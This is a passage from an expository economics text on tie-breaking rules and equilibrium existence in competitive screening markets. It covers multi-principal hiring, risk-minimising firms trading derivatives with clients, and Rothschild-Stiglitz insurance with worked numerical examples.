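The equilibria that Chade and Swinkels find fit this result. Tied firms mostly have an equal chance of winning the customer, which does no harm when only single types on the boundaries between firms are indifferent. If neighbouring firms are more alike, they may tie over a whole interval of types, but then both offer those types a contract that earns nothing, so profits don't depend on who serves them. However, Chade and Swinkels use efficient tie-breaking to prove that a mixed equilibrium exists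 when the firms are too similar for their proof of a pure equilibrium to apply. Whether a sensible pure equilibrium exists in that case is an open question.

Olszewski and Siegel's test, which compares the players' separate gains with their best joint total, relies on the same ability to win a tie. They call this favourable tie-breaking. An all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays her bid even if she loses, passes the test with an ordinary lottery for ties. Suppose two bidders value the prize at 3 and 2 and both bid 1. Their best joint total is $3-2=1$, reached by giving the prize to the bidder who values it more. Each could instead win by bidding slightly more, which would give the first almost 2 or the second almost 1. These separate gains add up to nearly 3, well above the joint total. The proof uses the award to the higher-value bidder only for comparison, so the auction doesn't have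 to break ties that way.

The test fails in the auction with values of 1 and $v$. At a tie at 1, bidder 2 could gain $v-1$ by winning and bidder 1 could gain nothing. Their separate gains add up to no more than the best joint total, which is also $v-1$. A lottery therefore causes trouble when one side is just breaking even and would gain nothing by winning the tie. It causes none in a first-price auction for an object whose value is the same for every bidder because, as Olszewski and Siegel observe, the bidders' total payoff is then the value minus the highest bid, whoever wins.

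The argument from price cuts also requires that firms can change prices in small steps. In the earlier one-buyer market, firm 1 has a cost of 0, firm 2 has a cost of 1, and the buyer values the product at 3. If firms must charge whole numbers and a coin decides ties, both can charge 2 in equilibrium. Firm 1 expects to earn 1 and would earn the same by cutting its price to 1, while firm 2 expects to earn 0.5 and would earn nothing at a price of 1. Half the time the high-cost firm makes the sale, which wastes 0.5 on average. Sending the tied buyer to firm 1 removes the waste, and both firms still charge 2. Few markets have price steps this coarse, but a law that fixes prices has the same effect.

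### Two employers and one worker

Briceño-Arias, Hernández-Santibáñez and Moreno-Garrido (2026), in *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent*, reach a similar conclusion for a setting where the agent's effort is hidden but her type is not. Two risk-neutral principals compete to hire her, and she can work for only one of them. If the two offers are equally good for her, she works for principal $i$ with a fixed probability $\gamma_i$, which the paper calls her bias.

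In any pure equilibrium the offers must be equally good, because a principal whose offer was strictly better could pay less and still hire her. If principal $i$ would profit from hiring her, then $\gamma_i$ must be 1. Otherwise it could raise her pay by a tiny amount and hire her for certain. If it would lose money by hiring her, $\gamma_i$ must be 0. (The first step assumes that it is possible to make the agent slightly better off, which is true if pay is bounded and she always values more of it.)

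Suppose the agent is risk-neutral. Principal 1 could earn 10 by hiring her at a utility of zero, and principal 2 could earn 7. Each unit of utility she receives reduces her employer's profit by one unit. In equilibrium, both offers give her the same utility, between 7 and 10, and she works for principal 1. If she chose principal 1 only 99 per cent of the time when the offers tied, there would be no pure-strategy equilibrium. If both principals could earn the same amount, how she breaks ties would no longer matter, and competition would raise her utility until neither could profit.

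A pure equilibrium requires the agent to have the right bias, but the model does not explain why she would have it, since she gains nothing from it. The closest thing to an explanation is that principal 1 can offer her a small raise. At a utility of 7.01, principal 1 can still earn 2.99, and principal 2 cannot match the offer without losing money. This is not an exact equilibrium, because principal 1 could always make a slightly smaller raise, but it is within 0.01 of one and needs no cooperation from the agent.

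The argument is easier with hidden effort than with hidden types. When the agent's type is known, a principal can improve its offer without attracting other types or having to give its existing customers better terms. With hidden types, a principal may have to lower all its prices to win a tie, though this still costs little if the cut is small enough. Briceño-Arias and colleagues note that Biglaiser and Mezzetti's 1993 model, which includes both hidden effort and hidden types, simply assumes that an indifferent agent works for the principal with the highest payoff.

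### What a regulator would have to know

To impose the efficient rule, a regulator must be able to compare $\pi_1(t)$ and $\pi_2(t)$ for every type that might tie, under any menus the firms might post. With private values, the regulator needs to know which contract the customer would take from each firm and how much each contract earns. The customer can name the two contracts, and lying could not get her an offer she likes better. The prices are public, but the costs are harder to learn because the firms know them and have reason to misstate them.

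Suppose the basic and premium makers from the earlier example both offer quality 3 at a price of 12. The product costs the basic maker 10.5 and the premium maker 11.5, so customers who are indifferent between the two offers should go to the basic maker. But if the regulator relies on the firms' cost reports, the premium maker can get these customers by claiming a cost of 10, and serving each of them then costs 1 more than necessary. Price competition avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on reports. The premium maker cannot profitably charge less than 11.5, so the basic maker can win the customers by charging slightly less than that.

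Under common values, the regulator would also need to know each firm's profit on each type, not just on each contract. If effort is hidden, it would also have to work out how each principal would design its contract. The numerical method of Briceño-Arias and colleagues does this by solving each principal's contracting problem at different levels of utility for the agent until it finds the level at which that principal's profit changes sign. Its inputs include the effect of effort on output and the agent's cost of effort.

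With private values and exclusive contracts, the rule is redundant if an equilibrium already exists and firms can change their prices by small amounts. If breaking ties by coin toss rules out an equilibrium, the practical loss may still be small, since the low-cost firm in the one-buyer market can undercut its rival by as little as it likes. A regulator is more useful when prices are rigid. It may also be needed when firms trade to shed risk, because a firm that wins a tied customer with a better offer can end up with more risk than before.

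## Firms that trade to reduce their own risk

An insurer that has sold cover against bad weather loses money in a bad year. In the second model of Horst and Moreno-Bromberg, two firms in this position try to reduce their risk by paying clients to take on part of it. Each firm writes contracts that pay the client more when the firm does well and less when it does badly, so the firm gives up income in good years and bears less of the loss in bad ones. Clients dislike variance, and only the client knows how much she dislikes it.

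As in the example in the first section, a client of type $\theta$ values a payout $X$ at $E[X]-\theta\,\mathrm{Var}[X]$, where $\theta$ lies between some $a>0$ and 1. A firm can always move the average payout into the price, so let every payout have mean zero. A client then accepts a contract only if the firm pays her at least $\theta\,\mathrm{Var}[X]$. Write $w(\theta)$ for the payment and $v(\theta)=w(\theta)-\theta\,\mathrm{Var}[X(\theta)]$ for what the client gains. Variance plays the part that quality played in the earlier market, except that a client's gain falls as her type rises, so incentive compatibility requires

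$$v'(\theta)=-\mathrm{Var}[X(\theta)]\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad w(\theta)=v(\theta)-\theta v'(\theta).$$

Once a firm has chosen $v$, it has fixed how much risk each type takes and how much she is paid.

Horst and Moreno-Bromberg (2007), in *Risk Minimization and Optimal Derivative Design in a Principal Agent Game*, had already studied the case of one firm. They proved that the firm has a best menu, and that a firm with no risk of its own sells nothing, because it would have to pay clients to bear a risk it had created.

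### What counts as risk

A risk measure $\varrho$ turns an uncertain position into an amount of money. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg use convex risk measures, which satisfy three conditions. A position that never pays less than another has no more risk (monotonicity). Adding an amount of cash $m$ lowers the risk by exactly $m$ (cash invariance). And diversification does not hurt:

$$\varrho(\lambda X+(1-\lambda)Y)\;\le\;\lambda\varrho(X)+(1-\lambda)\varrho(Y)\qquad\text{for } 0\le\lambda\le 1 .$$

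A convex measure is coherent if doubling a position also doubles its risk. The existence results also require that the measure depend only on the probabilities of gains and losses (law invariance) and that it not jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of positions (the Fatou property).

The entropic risk measure is

$$\varrho(X)=\frac1\gamma\,\ln E\big[e^{-\gamma X}\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the firm's aversion to risk. Take $\gamma=2$ and a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 2. The average loss is 1, but the entropic risk is about 1.66, because the formula gives large losses extra weight. If a position is normally distributed, the entropic risk equals the average loss plus $\gamma/2$ times the variance. Another common measure, average value at risk, is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of cases, say.

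Let $W_i$ be firm $i$'s position before trade and $f_i(\theta)$ the share of type $\theta$ that it serves. By cash invariance, its cost after trade is

$$A_i=\varrho_i\Big(W_i-\int X_i(\theta)f_i(\theta)\,\mu(d\theta)\Big)+\int w_i(\theta)f_i(\theta)\,\mu(d\theta),$$

which is the risk it keeps plus what it pays its clients. (The later paper's preprint has a misprint that gives the trades the wrong sign. The 2007 paper has the right one.)

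### Two firms and a limited number of clients

A small example shows how the firms' interests conflict. Suppose both positions are normal with mean zero, with standard deviations of 3 for firm 1 and 2 for firm 2. Both firms have $\gamma=2$, so risk is variance. There are 2 million clients, with types spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. From here on, clients and money are in millions. Every contract has a payout with standard deviation 1 that moves exactly in step with the issuing firm's position. Each million clients therefore lowers the standard deviation of the firm they deal with by 1, and all the clients together can lower the two firms' standard deviations by a combined 2.

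| | Firm 1's variance | Firm 2's variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| All clients to firm 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Even split | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 75 per cent to firm 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The best split leaves both firms with a standard deviation of 1.5. Beyond that point, moving another client to firm 1 would save firm 1 less than it would cost firm 2.

The most cautious clients, with $\theta=1$, need a payment of 1 to accept the contract. The firms cannot identify these clients, so they must pay every client 1, for a total of 2. At the best split, firm 1 pays 1.5 of this and firm 2 pays 0.5, so their costs are 3.75 and 2.75. But if firm 1 paid slightly more than its rival, it would win the whole market and reduce its cost to about $1+2=3$. Firm 2 could do the same and reduce its cost to about 2. Each firm wants all the clients, so the 75:25 split will not last unless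 someone enforces it.

This changes when clients receive more for the same contracts:

| Total paid to clients | Firm 1 with 75% | Firm 1 outbids | Firm 1 withdraws | Firm 2 with 25% | Firm 2 outbids | Firm 2 withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.75 | 3 | 9 | 2.75 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 8.25 | 9 | 9 | 4.25 | 8 | 4 |

For payments between 5 and 7, neither firm gains by outbidding its rival or by withdrawing, so neither move would upset the best split, even without a regulator. Below 5, firm 1 wants the whole market, and above 7, firm 2 would rather not trade. A firm could also deviate in other ways, such as by redesigning its contracts.

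### Why the earlier existence proof fails

The existence theorem for profit-maximising firms relied on a small price cut. This cut protects a firm's profit because the amount the firm earns from each client does not depend on its other clients.

A firm that trades to reduce its own risk cannot value each client separately, because each additional client reduces that risk by less. Firm 2's first million clients reduce its variance from 4 to 1, and its second million from 1 to 0. Suppose the clients receive 6 in total, or 3 per million. With a quarter of the market, firm 2's cost is 3.75. If it paid clients slightly more to protect this position, it would attract the whole market and its cost would rise to 6.

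Firm 2 could keep about a quarter of the market by offering slightly less risk for slightly less pay, which would attract only clients above a chosen level of caution. But the right contract depends on what firm 1 is offering, whereas the proof for random menus needs a single menu that protects the firm whatever its rival posts. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg expect that risk-minimising firms will not generally have such a menu, though they do not prove it.

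Horst and Moreno-Bromberg also object to random menus on principle. If a rival's random choice leaves a firm with a loss of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the usual method averages the two risk assessments and gets 1. The entropic risk of the same coin toss is 1.66. A convex risk measure in effect evaluates the loss under many possible probability distributions, penalises the less plausible ones, and takes the worst result. Averaging over the rival's menus would apply this caution to weather risk but not to the rival's choice, which they consider inconsistent.

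This objection can be avoided, at least for the entropic measure. Ranking positions by entropic risk is the same as ranking them by the expected value of $-e^{-\gamma X}$, an ordinary expected utility, and the firm can include the rival's randomness in that expectation. The firm's payoff is then linear in its own probabilities, as the existence theorems require, but the firm must still be able to protect that payoff.

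### Proving that a best allocation exists

Horst and Moreno-Bromberg therefore stop looking for a Nash equilibrium and ask what a planner would choose. A socially efficient allocation is a pair of menus and a tie-breaking rule that minimise $A_1+A_2$, subject to incentive compatibility, the clients' right to refuse, and $A_i\le\varrho_i(W_i)$ for each firm. They prove that such an allocation exists by choosing the contracts first, then the tie-breaking rule, and finally the clients' gains.

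Once the gains $v_1$ and $v_2$ and the tie-breaking rule are fixed, so are payments to clients, and neither firm's contracts affect the other's risk. Each firm therefore has a separate problem, which is to choose payouts that minimise its own risk when type $\theta$'s payout must have variance exactly $-v_i'(\theta)$. Averaging two payouts that meet this requirement usually gives one with too little variance, so the proof first allows any variance up to $-v_i'(\theta)$. This gives a standard convex problem, which has a solution. The proof then restores the missing variance by adding a payout to some clients' contracts and subtracting it from others'. These adjustments cancel across clients, so the firm's own position does not change.

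The best contracts have a simple form:

$$X_i(\theta)=\sqrt{-v_i'(\theta)}\;Z_i .$$

All of a firm's clients hold the same random payout $Z_i$, which has a standard deviation of 1, in different amounts. The amount depends on the client's type and the payout on the firm's position. (The derivation breaks down if the clients could absorb all of a firm's risk, because the firm would then have nothing left to hedge.)

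**The tie-breaking rule.** With contracts of this form, the rule affects firm $i$'s risk only through one number, the total amount of risk its clients absorb:

$$a_i=\int \sqrt{-v_i'(\theta)}\,f_i(\theta)\,\mu(d\theta).$$

The rule does not affect the firms' total payments. If two menus give the same gain over a range of types, their slopes are also equal there, so both firms would pay those clients the same.

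A sequence of rules whose total risk approaches the lowest possible value may not itself converge. For example, the rules might send alternate slices of the type range to firm 1 and firm 2, with the slices getting thinner along the sequence. On average, however, such rules approach one that splits every type evenly. The numbers $a_i$ converge, the payouts $Z_i$ converge in a similar average sense, and so does the product $a_iZ_i$. By the Fatou property, the total risk of the limiting rule is no higher than the value the sequence approaches. Separating the number from the payout is essential because the product of two quantities that converge only on average need not converge to the product of their limits.

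**Clients' gains.** The last step is to choose $v_1$ and $v_2$. These functions are convex, and the limits on the available contracts bound their size and slope, so any sequence of them has a subsequence that converges uniformly across types.

The division of the market may still jump at the limit. Suppose firm 2 offers every client $1/n$ more than firm 1. Firm 2 then serves everybody for every $n$, but at the limit all the clients are tied. The jump cannot increase the lowest total risk, because the planner can break the new ties as it likes, including by sending everyone to firm 2 as before. Any existing ties remain at the limit, so the planner only gains choices, and a best allocation therefore exists.

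This argument proves that the planner's problem has a solution. It does not cover what either firm would choose for itself, so a planner might need to enforce the solution, as at the payment of 2 in the small case.

### A constant split of the market

A rule that assigned every type separately would be hard to carry out. For entropic firms, Horst and Moreno-Bromberg show that a much simpler one does equally well. Since only the numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ matter, the planner can take the best allocation, have both firms offer each type the better of the two original gains, and send firm 1 the same fraction $K$ of every type, where

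$$K=\frac{\int\sqrt{-v'(\theta)}\,f_1(\theta)\,\mu(d\theta)}{\int\sqrt{-v'(\theta)}\,\mu(d\theta)},\qquad v=\max\{v_1,v_2\}.$$

Each firm sheds as much risk as before. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg call this a "fix-mix" rule, which in the small case gives firm 1 three quarters of the clients at every level of caution. They suggest the rule would be reasonable in retail banking, because banks offer clients much the same value and don't usually specialise by clients' attitude to risk. In regulated health insurance, where firms may not turn applicants away, a regulator could oversee the proportions.

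The result probably does not depend on the entropic measure. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg expect it to extend to other risk measures but do not prove it. A short argument supports this expectation. The standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations, so the combined payout that firm $i$'s clients take on has a standard deviation of at most $a_i$. If the firm is free to write any contract, it can also divide any mean-zero payout with a standard deviation up to $a_i$ among its clients in proportional slices (any unused variance can go into payouts that cancel across clients). The lowest risk it can reach then depends on its clients only through $a_i$, whatever risk measure it uses.

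However, a constant split can change what each firm pays. A firm that used to serve only the clients who were cheapest for the risk they absorbed now serves a cross-section of clients, so it pays more per unit of risk. Total payments stay the same, but one firm may end up worse off than without trade. If so, the split also requires a payment between the firms.

### Payments between firms

In the small case, firm 1 must make such a payment to firm 2 when clients receive 8 in total. At the 75:25 split, firm 2's cost is 4.25, but it would be 4 if the firm withdrew, so firm 2 needs at least 0.25. Firm 1's cost is 8.25, compared with 9 without trade, so it can pay up to 0.75. Any transfer from 0.25 to 0.75 leaves both firms willing to take part. By cash invariance, the transfer changes neither the firms' total cost nor the best split.

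The width of this range, 0.5, is the amount by which trade reduces the firms' total cost, from 13 to 12.5. It corresponds to the "rent of risk exchange" in *Optimal risk sharing for law invariant monetary utility functions* (Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi, 2007). In their model, two parties who know each other's preferences trade risk directly, with no clients and no hidden types. Cash invariance separates the problem into two stages, first finding the division of risk with the lowest total cost and then choosing a price that both sides will accept. Such a price always exists because the highest price the buyer will pay is at least as high as the lowest the seller will accept. The rent is the difference between these two prices.

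A party that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could claim the whole rent. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer. Jouini and colleagues note that experiments with this game suggest leaving the other side 30 or 40 per cent, but they expect more calculating behaviour in markets like the ones they study.

Horst and Moreno-Bromberg extend their existence proof to allocations with transfers supervised by a regulator. In the small case, the firms might agree on a transfer without a regulator. If firm 2 withdrew, firm 1's cost would be 9 whether it served all the clients or none, so it would rather pay firm 2 to stay. *Risk Sharing Among Many* (2025) offers another alternative to a regulator for groups that share risk among themselves. In its mechanism, the participants' choices in a subgame perfect equilibrium produce the allocation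 that maximises the sum of their utilities.

Whether the lowest total risk is a sensible goal depends on the risk measure. Jouini and colleagues prove that if one party uses average value at risk and the other uses the entropic measure, the first insures the second against all losses beyond some threshold, and so bears the extreme losses itself. They conclude that average value at risk is "not so prudent". A party that uses plain value at risk, which ignores how bad the worst cases are, will accept unlimited losses in those cases. A regulator that minimised the firms' total measured risk could thus concentrate the worst losses in the firm whose measure is least sensitive to them. *Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies with Risk-Averse Monetary Utilities* (2024) gives explicit formulas for the best division of risk under any law-invariant coherent measure.

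### The simulations

Horst and Moreno-Bromberg compute two examples with 14 states of the world. In the first, both firms use the entropic measure with $\gamma=2$:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before trade | 3.53 | 3.84 | 7.36 |
| Only firm 1 trades | 2.16 | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| Only firm 2 trades | 3.53 | 2.30 | 5.72 |
| Both trade, with the best tie-breaking rule | 2.17 | 2.67 | 5.39 |

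The firms split the market 0.42 to 0.58, and every client is better off than when firm 1 is the only seller.

Some of these figures are inconsistent. In the last row, 2.17 and 2.67 add up to 4.84, not 5.39. When only firm 2 trades, the total should be 5.83 instead of 5.72. If the total of 5.39 and firm 2's figure are right, firm 1's final risk would be 2.72. That would be more plausible than 2.17, which is barely higher than firm 1's risk when it has all the clients to itself. Total risk is lowest when both firms trade, whether that total is 4.84 or 5.39.

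That ranking was certain in advance, because the planner could have sent all the clients to one firm and chose not to. The simulation measures how much the second firm adds under the best tie-breaking rule. It does not compare regulated with unregulated competition, because Horst and Moreno-Bromberg did not compute an outcome in which each firm acts in its own interest.

In the second example, the firms use average value at risk at the 5 and 10 per cent levels, and total risk falls from 0.68 to 0.21. This looks like a much larger improvement, but the scale is different. Clients never pay more for a contract than its average payout, so trade cannot reduce a firm's average loss, and neither measure can be lower than that loss. The average losses add up to about 2.2 in the first example and 0.14 in the second. Trade therefore removes a little under 40 per cent of the removable risk in the first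 and nearly 90 per cent in the second. The positions in the second example are at least ten times smaller, and small risks are cheap to place because the pay clients require rises with the square of the risk. (One example in the 2007 paper fails this check. A firm with an average loss of 1.5 reportedly ends with a risk of 0.23.)

The entropic firms could do much better by trading with each other, because their worst losses fall in different states. If they pooled their positions and each took half, with no clients, each would have a risk of about 1.77, for a total of 3.54. Both firms would gain even without a cash payment, so neither would have to be forced into the exchange. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg's model allows firms to trade only with clients, which makes the division of clients matter more than it would if the firms could also reinsure each other.

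### Efficiency for firms and for clients

Horst and Moreno-Bromberg conclude that unregulated markets of this kind "cannot be guaranteed to be efficient". Their results support this claim, because the usual proof that an equilibrium exists fails and a best allocation may give firms a reason to deviate. But they do not show that an unregulated market has no equilibrium, or that every equilibrium is inefficient.

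Related models do have equilibria. Brinkmann (2023), in *Differentiation in Risk Profiles*, studies two dealers who insure clients with different degrees of risk aversion, and finds a unique price equilibrium once the dealers have chosen their own risk levels. *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (2014) finds a Nash equilibrium when parties with entropic preferences share risk strategically, and proves that it is unique for two parties. In a similar setting, *The effect of market power on risk sharing* finds that traders with much lower risk aversion than the rest take surplus from the others and make risk sharing less efficient. This loss comes from market power and can arise without hidden types.

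Whether an outcome is efficient also depends on the definition of efficiency. In the small case, raising the total payment from 2 to 6 changes neither the contracts nor the best split. The firms' total cost rises by 4, from 6.5 to 10.5, and the clients gain 4. By Horst and Moreno-Bromberg's definition this is a loss of efficiency, although the money has only moved from the firms to their clients.

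The same standard can also lead to the wrong contracts. If the two firms in the small case choose how much risk to place with each type, they minimise their total cost by giving type $\theta$ a standard deviation proportional to $1/(2\theta-a)$, with $a=0.2$ here. Horst and Moreno-Bromberg derived the same formula for a single firm that sells multiples of one product. The clients' total cost of bearing the risk would be lowest if the standard deviations were proportional to $1/\theta$ instead. The firms place too little risk with cautious clients to pay bold ones less, just as the monopolist in the quality market supplied poor quality to low types.

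Now suppose both firms offer 1.66 per unit of standard deviation and let clients choose how much to take. A client of type $\theta$ chooses $0.83/\theta$, which is the efficient pattern, and the clients absorb 3.34 in total.

| | Risk absorbed by clients | Firms' total cost | Clients' gain | Joint gain over no trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' total cost minimised | 2.89 | 5.27 | 0.91 | 8.64 |
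| Both firms pay 1.66 per unit | 3.34 | 6.92 | 2.77 | 8.85 |

The second row is a Nash equilibrium if about 65 per cent of the clients go to firm 1. To win a client from a rival that pays 1.66 per unit, a firm must pay at least 1.66 for each unit she absorbs. At that rate firm 1 wants to shed 2.17 units and firm 2 wants to shed 1.17, and the 65:35 split gives them these amounts. If clients with equal offers chose by coin toss, firm 1 would get too few, but it could attract nearly the number it wants by paying some of them slightly more.

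This equilibrium is inefficient by Horst and Moreno-Bromberg's standard because the firms' total cost could be lower. If the clients' gains are also counted, the equilibrium is better than the allocation the paper calls socially efficient, which is the one a cartel of the two firms would choose. A regulator that enforced the cartel's choice would lower the firms' total cost by about 1.7 and reduce their clients' gains by about 1.9.

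## Exclusive contracts when the customer's type affects the firm's cost

In an insurance market with common values, an insurer that offers slightly better terms may attract the high-risk customers it doesn't want. Firms can therefore no longer rely on the small price cut that protected their profits under private values.

Rothschild and Stiglitz studied this market assuming that each customer can hold only one policy. One example illustrates most of the possible outcomes. Every customer has wealth of 100, may lose 75 of it, and has utility equal to the square root of her wealth. The probability of a loss is 0.2 for low risks and 0.4 for high risks, and only the customer knows which she is. Insurers maximize expected profit, and new ones can enter freely.

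A policy written as (88, 69) leaves the customer, after the premium, with 88 if she has no loss and 69 if she has one. It is worth 84 to her if she likes it as much as a certain 84. Without insurance everyone has (100, 25), which is worth 81 to a low risk and 64 to a high risk. If insurers could see types, competition would give both groups full cover at a fair premium, leaving low risks with 85 and high risks with 70.

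### Limiting cover to separate customers

When types are hidden, high risks would also buy the policy that leaves 85, and an insurer would lose 15 on each of them. It can keep them away by limiting the cover. Let the low-risk policy be $(x_1,x_2)$. It breaks even on low risks, and is worth no more than 70 to high risks, if

$$0.8x_1+0.2x_2=85 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\sqrt{x_1}+0.4\sqrt{x_2}=\sqrt{70}.$$

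The solution is about (96.8, 38.0). A low-risk customer pays a premium of 3.2 and receives 16.2 if she has a loss, just over a fifth of the loss. The policy is worth 82.8 to her.

This pair of policies, full cover for high risks and limited cover for low risks, is the only possible pure equilibrium. High risks cannot end up with less than 70, because an insurer could then sell full cover at a slightly lower premium and profit whoever bought it. They cannot end up with more unless low risks subsidise them, and a rival could then attract those low risks away. Low risks like (96.8, 38.0) best among the policies that break even on them and do not tempt high risks.

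Hidden information leaves each low risk 2.2 worse off than full cover at a fair premium would. High risks gain nothing from this loss, since they would have 70 even if there were no low risks in the market. Rothschild and Stiglitz call the loss completely dissipative.

The allocation also depends on how customers break a tie, in this case between policies rather than firms. High-risk customers are indifferent between full cover and the low-risk policy, and an insurer loses 3.2 on each one who takes the low-risk policy. The tie-breaking rule that maximises the firms' total profit assigns all high-risk customers to full cover. Nobody has to enforce this rule, because an insurer can make these customers strictly prefer full cover by very slightly reducing the cover on the low-risk policy.

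Rothschild and Stiglitz argue that an insurer would not survive if it set only a price per unit of cover and let customers choose the amount, because a rival could attract its low-risk customers with a limited policy and leave it with the high-risk ones. The rival must be sure that its customers hold no other insurance. Many policies achieve this by paying only for losses that no other policy covers. Insurers also have reason to limit a customer's total cover because someone with too much might want the accident to happen.

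### Why a better policy for everyone does not last

Now suppose that 10 per cent of customers are high risks. The average probability of a loss is 0.22, so an insurer would break even if it sold everyone full cover at a premium of 16.5, which would leave each customer with 83.5. Both groups prefer this to the separate policies, which are worth 82.8 to low risks and 70 to high risks.

But a rival can offer (88, 69). This is worth 84.0 to low risks, who switch, and 80.1 to high risks, who stay. The rival earns 0.8 on each low risk. The original insurer keeps only the high risks and loses 13.5 on each. Taking a competitor's profitable customers in this way is called cream-skimming.

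The rival's policy attracts only low risks because the two groups value cover differently. Starting from full cover, a low risk would give up almost 4 units of wealth after a loss for one more unit without a loss, because she is four times as likely to avoid a loss as to have one. A high risk would give up only 1.5. Buyers of the rival's policy give up about 3.2, which is between the two. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that some such policy exists near any policy that both groups buy. A tie-breaking rule can't stop low risks from switching, because both groups have strict preferences, but a law making the common policy compulsory could.

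So the common policy is not an equilibrium. Neither are the separate policies, because an insurer could attract everyone away from them with a common policy that offers full cover for slightly more than 16.5, and make a profit. The market therefore has no pure equilibrium.

### How the outcome depends on the share of high risks

The separate policies do not depend on how many high risks there are, but the cost of subsidising high risks does. The table compares what low risks get from the separate policies with what they get from two alternatives. The first is the best common policy, which is the one low risks like most among single policies that break even when everyone buys them. The second is the best menu, which is the pair of policies low risks like most among pairs that break even overall and leave high risks with at least 70.

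| Share of high risks | Low risks: separate policies | Low risks: best common policy | Low risks: best menu | High risks: best menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.84 | 83.69 | 83.73 | 79.26 |
| 22% | 82.84 | 82.56 | 82.90 | 72.34 |
| 30% | 82.84 | 82.01 | 82.84 | 70.00 |

If fewer than about 19 per cent of customers are high risks, a single common policy, which need not offer full cover, is enough to upset the separate policies. If 10 per cent are high risks, the best common policy is (87.6, 68.8), which low risks slightly prefer to receiving 83.5 for certain.

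When high risks make up between about 19 and 26 per cent of customers, no common policy attracts low risks, but a menu with a cross-subsidy does. At 22 per cent, an insurer can offer high risks full cover that leaves them with 72.3 and offer low risks (94.2, 45.0). It loses 2.3 on each high risk and earns 0.66 on each low risk, and therefore breaks even. The subsidy makes high risks less tempted by the low-risk policy, so the insurer can increase that policy's cover, and low risks accept a higher premium in return. Low risks gain 0.06 and high risks gain 2.3. By making both policies slightly less generous, the insurer can earn a profit and still attract everyone.

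Above about 26 per cent, even a small subsidy costs low risks more than the extra cover is worth to them. The separate policies are then both an equilibrium and second-best efficient.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on how many policies an insurer may offer. Rothschild and Stiglitz's main model allows one per insurer, and the separate policies then remain an equilibrium even though a menu would make everyone better off. They had once thought the restriction harmless, because an insurer with one profitable policy and one losing policy does better to drop the losing one. A cross-subsidy therefore cannot last in equilibrium, but an insurer may still profit by using one to break an equilibrium.

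Allowing menus removes the inefficient equilibrium without putting another pure equilibrium in its place. As Picard (2009) points out, the candidate allocation stays the same and equilibrium becomes less likely to exist. But whenever a pure equilibrium does exist with menus, it is efficient. Farinha Luz (2017), in *Characterization and uniqueness of equilibrium in competitive insurance*, gives the exact condition for any utility function $u$. With $\lambda$ for the share of high risks and $c_H$ for what they have under full cover, it is

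$$u'(c_H)\left[\frac{1}{u'(x_1)}-\frac{1}{u'(x_2)}\right]\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left[\frac{p_H}{p_L}-\frac{1-p_H}{1-p_L}\right],$$

where $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the two groups' probabilities of loss. In the example this gives a threshold of 26 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on how different the groups are. If the low risks' probability of loss were 0.3 instead of 0.2, high risks would have to make up 44 per cent of the market before a pure equilibrium existed. If it were 0.1, 12 per cent would be enough. Pooling costs low risks less when the groups are similar, so a pooled policy can more easily draw customers away from the separate policies. Rothschild and Stiglitz report John Riley's result that an equilibrium of their kind never exists if probabilities of loss vary continuously across customers, because some customers are always close enough in risk for a pooled policy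 to be profitable.

These problems can arise even when customers do not know their own risk precisely. Rothschild and Stiglitz consider a market in which everyone believes she has the same probability of loss, but lower-risk customers are also less risk-averse. A single policy that gives everyone full cover still fails, because a rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower premium and attract the less risk-averse customers, who are cheaper to insure.

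### Insurers that choose their menus at random

Dasgupta and Maskin (1986), in *The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games, 2*, proved that the insurance game has an equilibrium if firms may randomise, but they described it only in part. Farinha Luz solves for it explicitly and proves that no other symmetric equilibrium exists. Above the 26 per cent threshold, the equilibrium consists of the separate policies. Below the threshold, each insurer offers a menu with a randomly chosen subsidy $k$ for each high risk.

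When 10 per cent of customers are high risks, $k$ lies between 0 and 9.3. A menu with subsidy $k$ gives high risks $70+k$ and low risks the best policy that the remaining money can fund without attracting high risks. Over this range, a larger subsidy makes both groups better off, so the insurer that draws the largest $k$ serves the whole market and breaks even, while the others sell nothing.

Cream-skimming fails because an insurer no longer knows which offer it has to beat. Suppose it improves its low-risk policy but not its high-risk one. It will win low risks from some rivals without also taking their high risks, but it also has to give better terms to the low risks it would have won anyway. With two insurers, these effects balance if

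$$f(k)\,P_L(k)\;=\;F(k)\,c(k)\,U_L'(k),$$

where $F(k)$ is the probability that the rival offers a subsidy of at most $k$ and $f(k)$ is its density. $P_L(k)$ is the profit on a low risk, $U_L'(k)$ is the rate at which her utility rises with $k$, and $c(k)$ is the cost to the insurer of raising her utility by one unit while the high-risk policy stays the same. The left side is the gain from winning more low risks, and the right side is the cost of the better terms.

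The insurer loses money on larger moves in the same direction. As the gap between the two policies widens, it has to offer low risks less cover to keep high risks away, and must compensate them with a lower premium.

Solving the equation for the example gives a median subsidy of about 3.7 from each insurer. Customers take the better of two offers, and the median subsidy in the better offer is about 5.0. At that subsidy, high risks have 75 and low risks have a policy worth 83.5. Both groups do better than with the separate policies but worse than with the best menu, which would give them 79.3 and 83.7. Because an insurer almost never draws exactly the largest subsidy, the outcome is almost always second-best inefficient.

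Customers do worse when there are more insurers. For cream-skimming to be unprofitable, the best offer among an insurer's rivals must have the same distribution however many rivals there are, so each insurer becomes less generous as the number of insurers grows. Customers see one more offer than any insurer competes against, but that extra offer adds less as insurers become less generous. In the example, the median of the best subsidy falls from 5.0 with two insurers towards 3.7 with very many.

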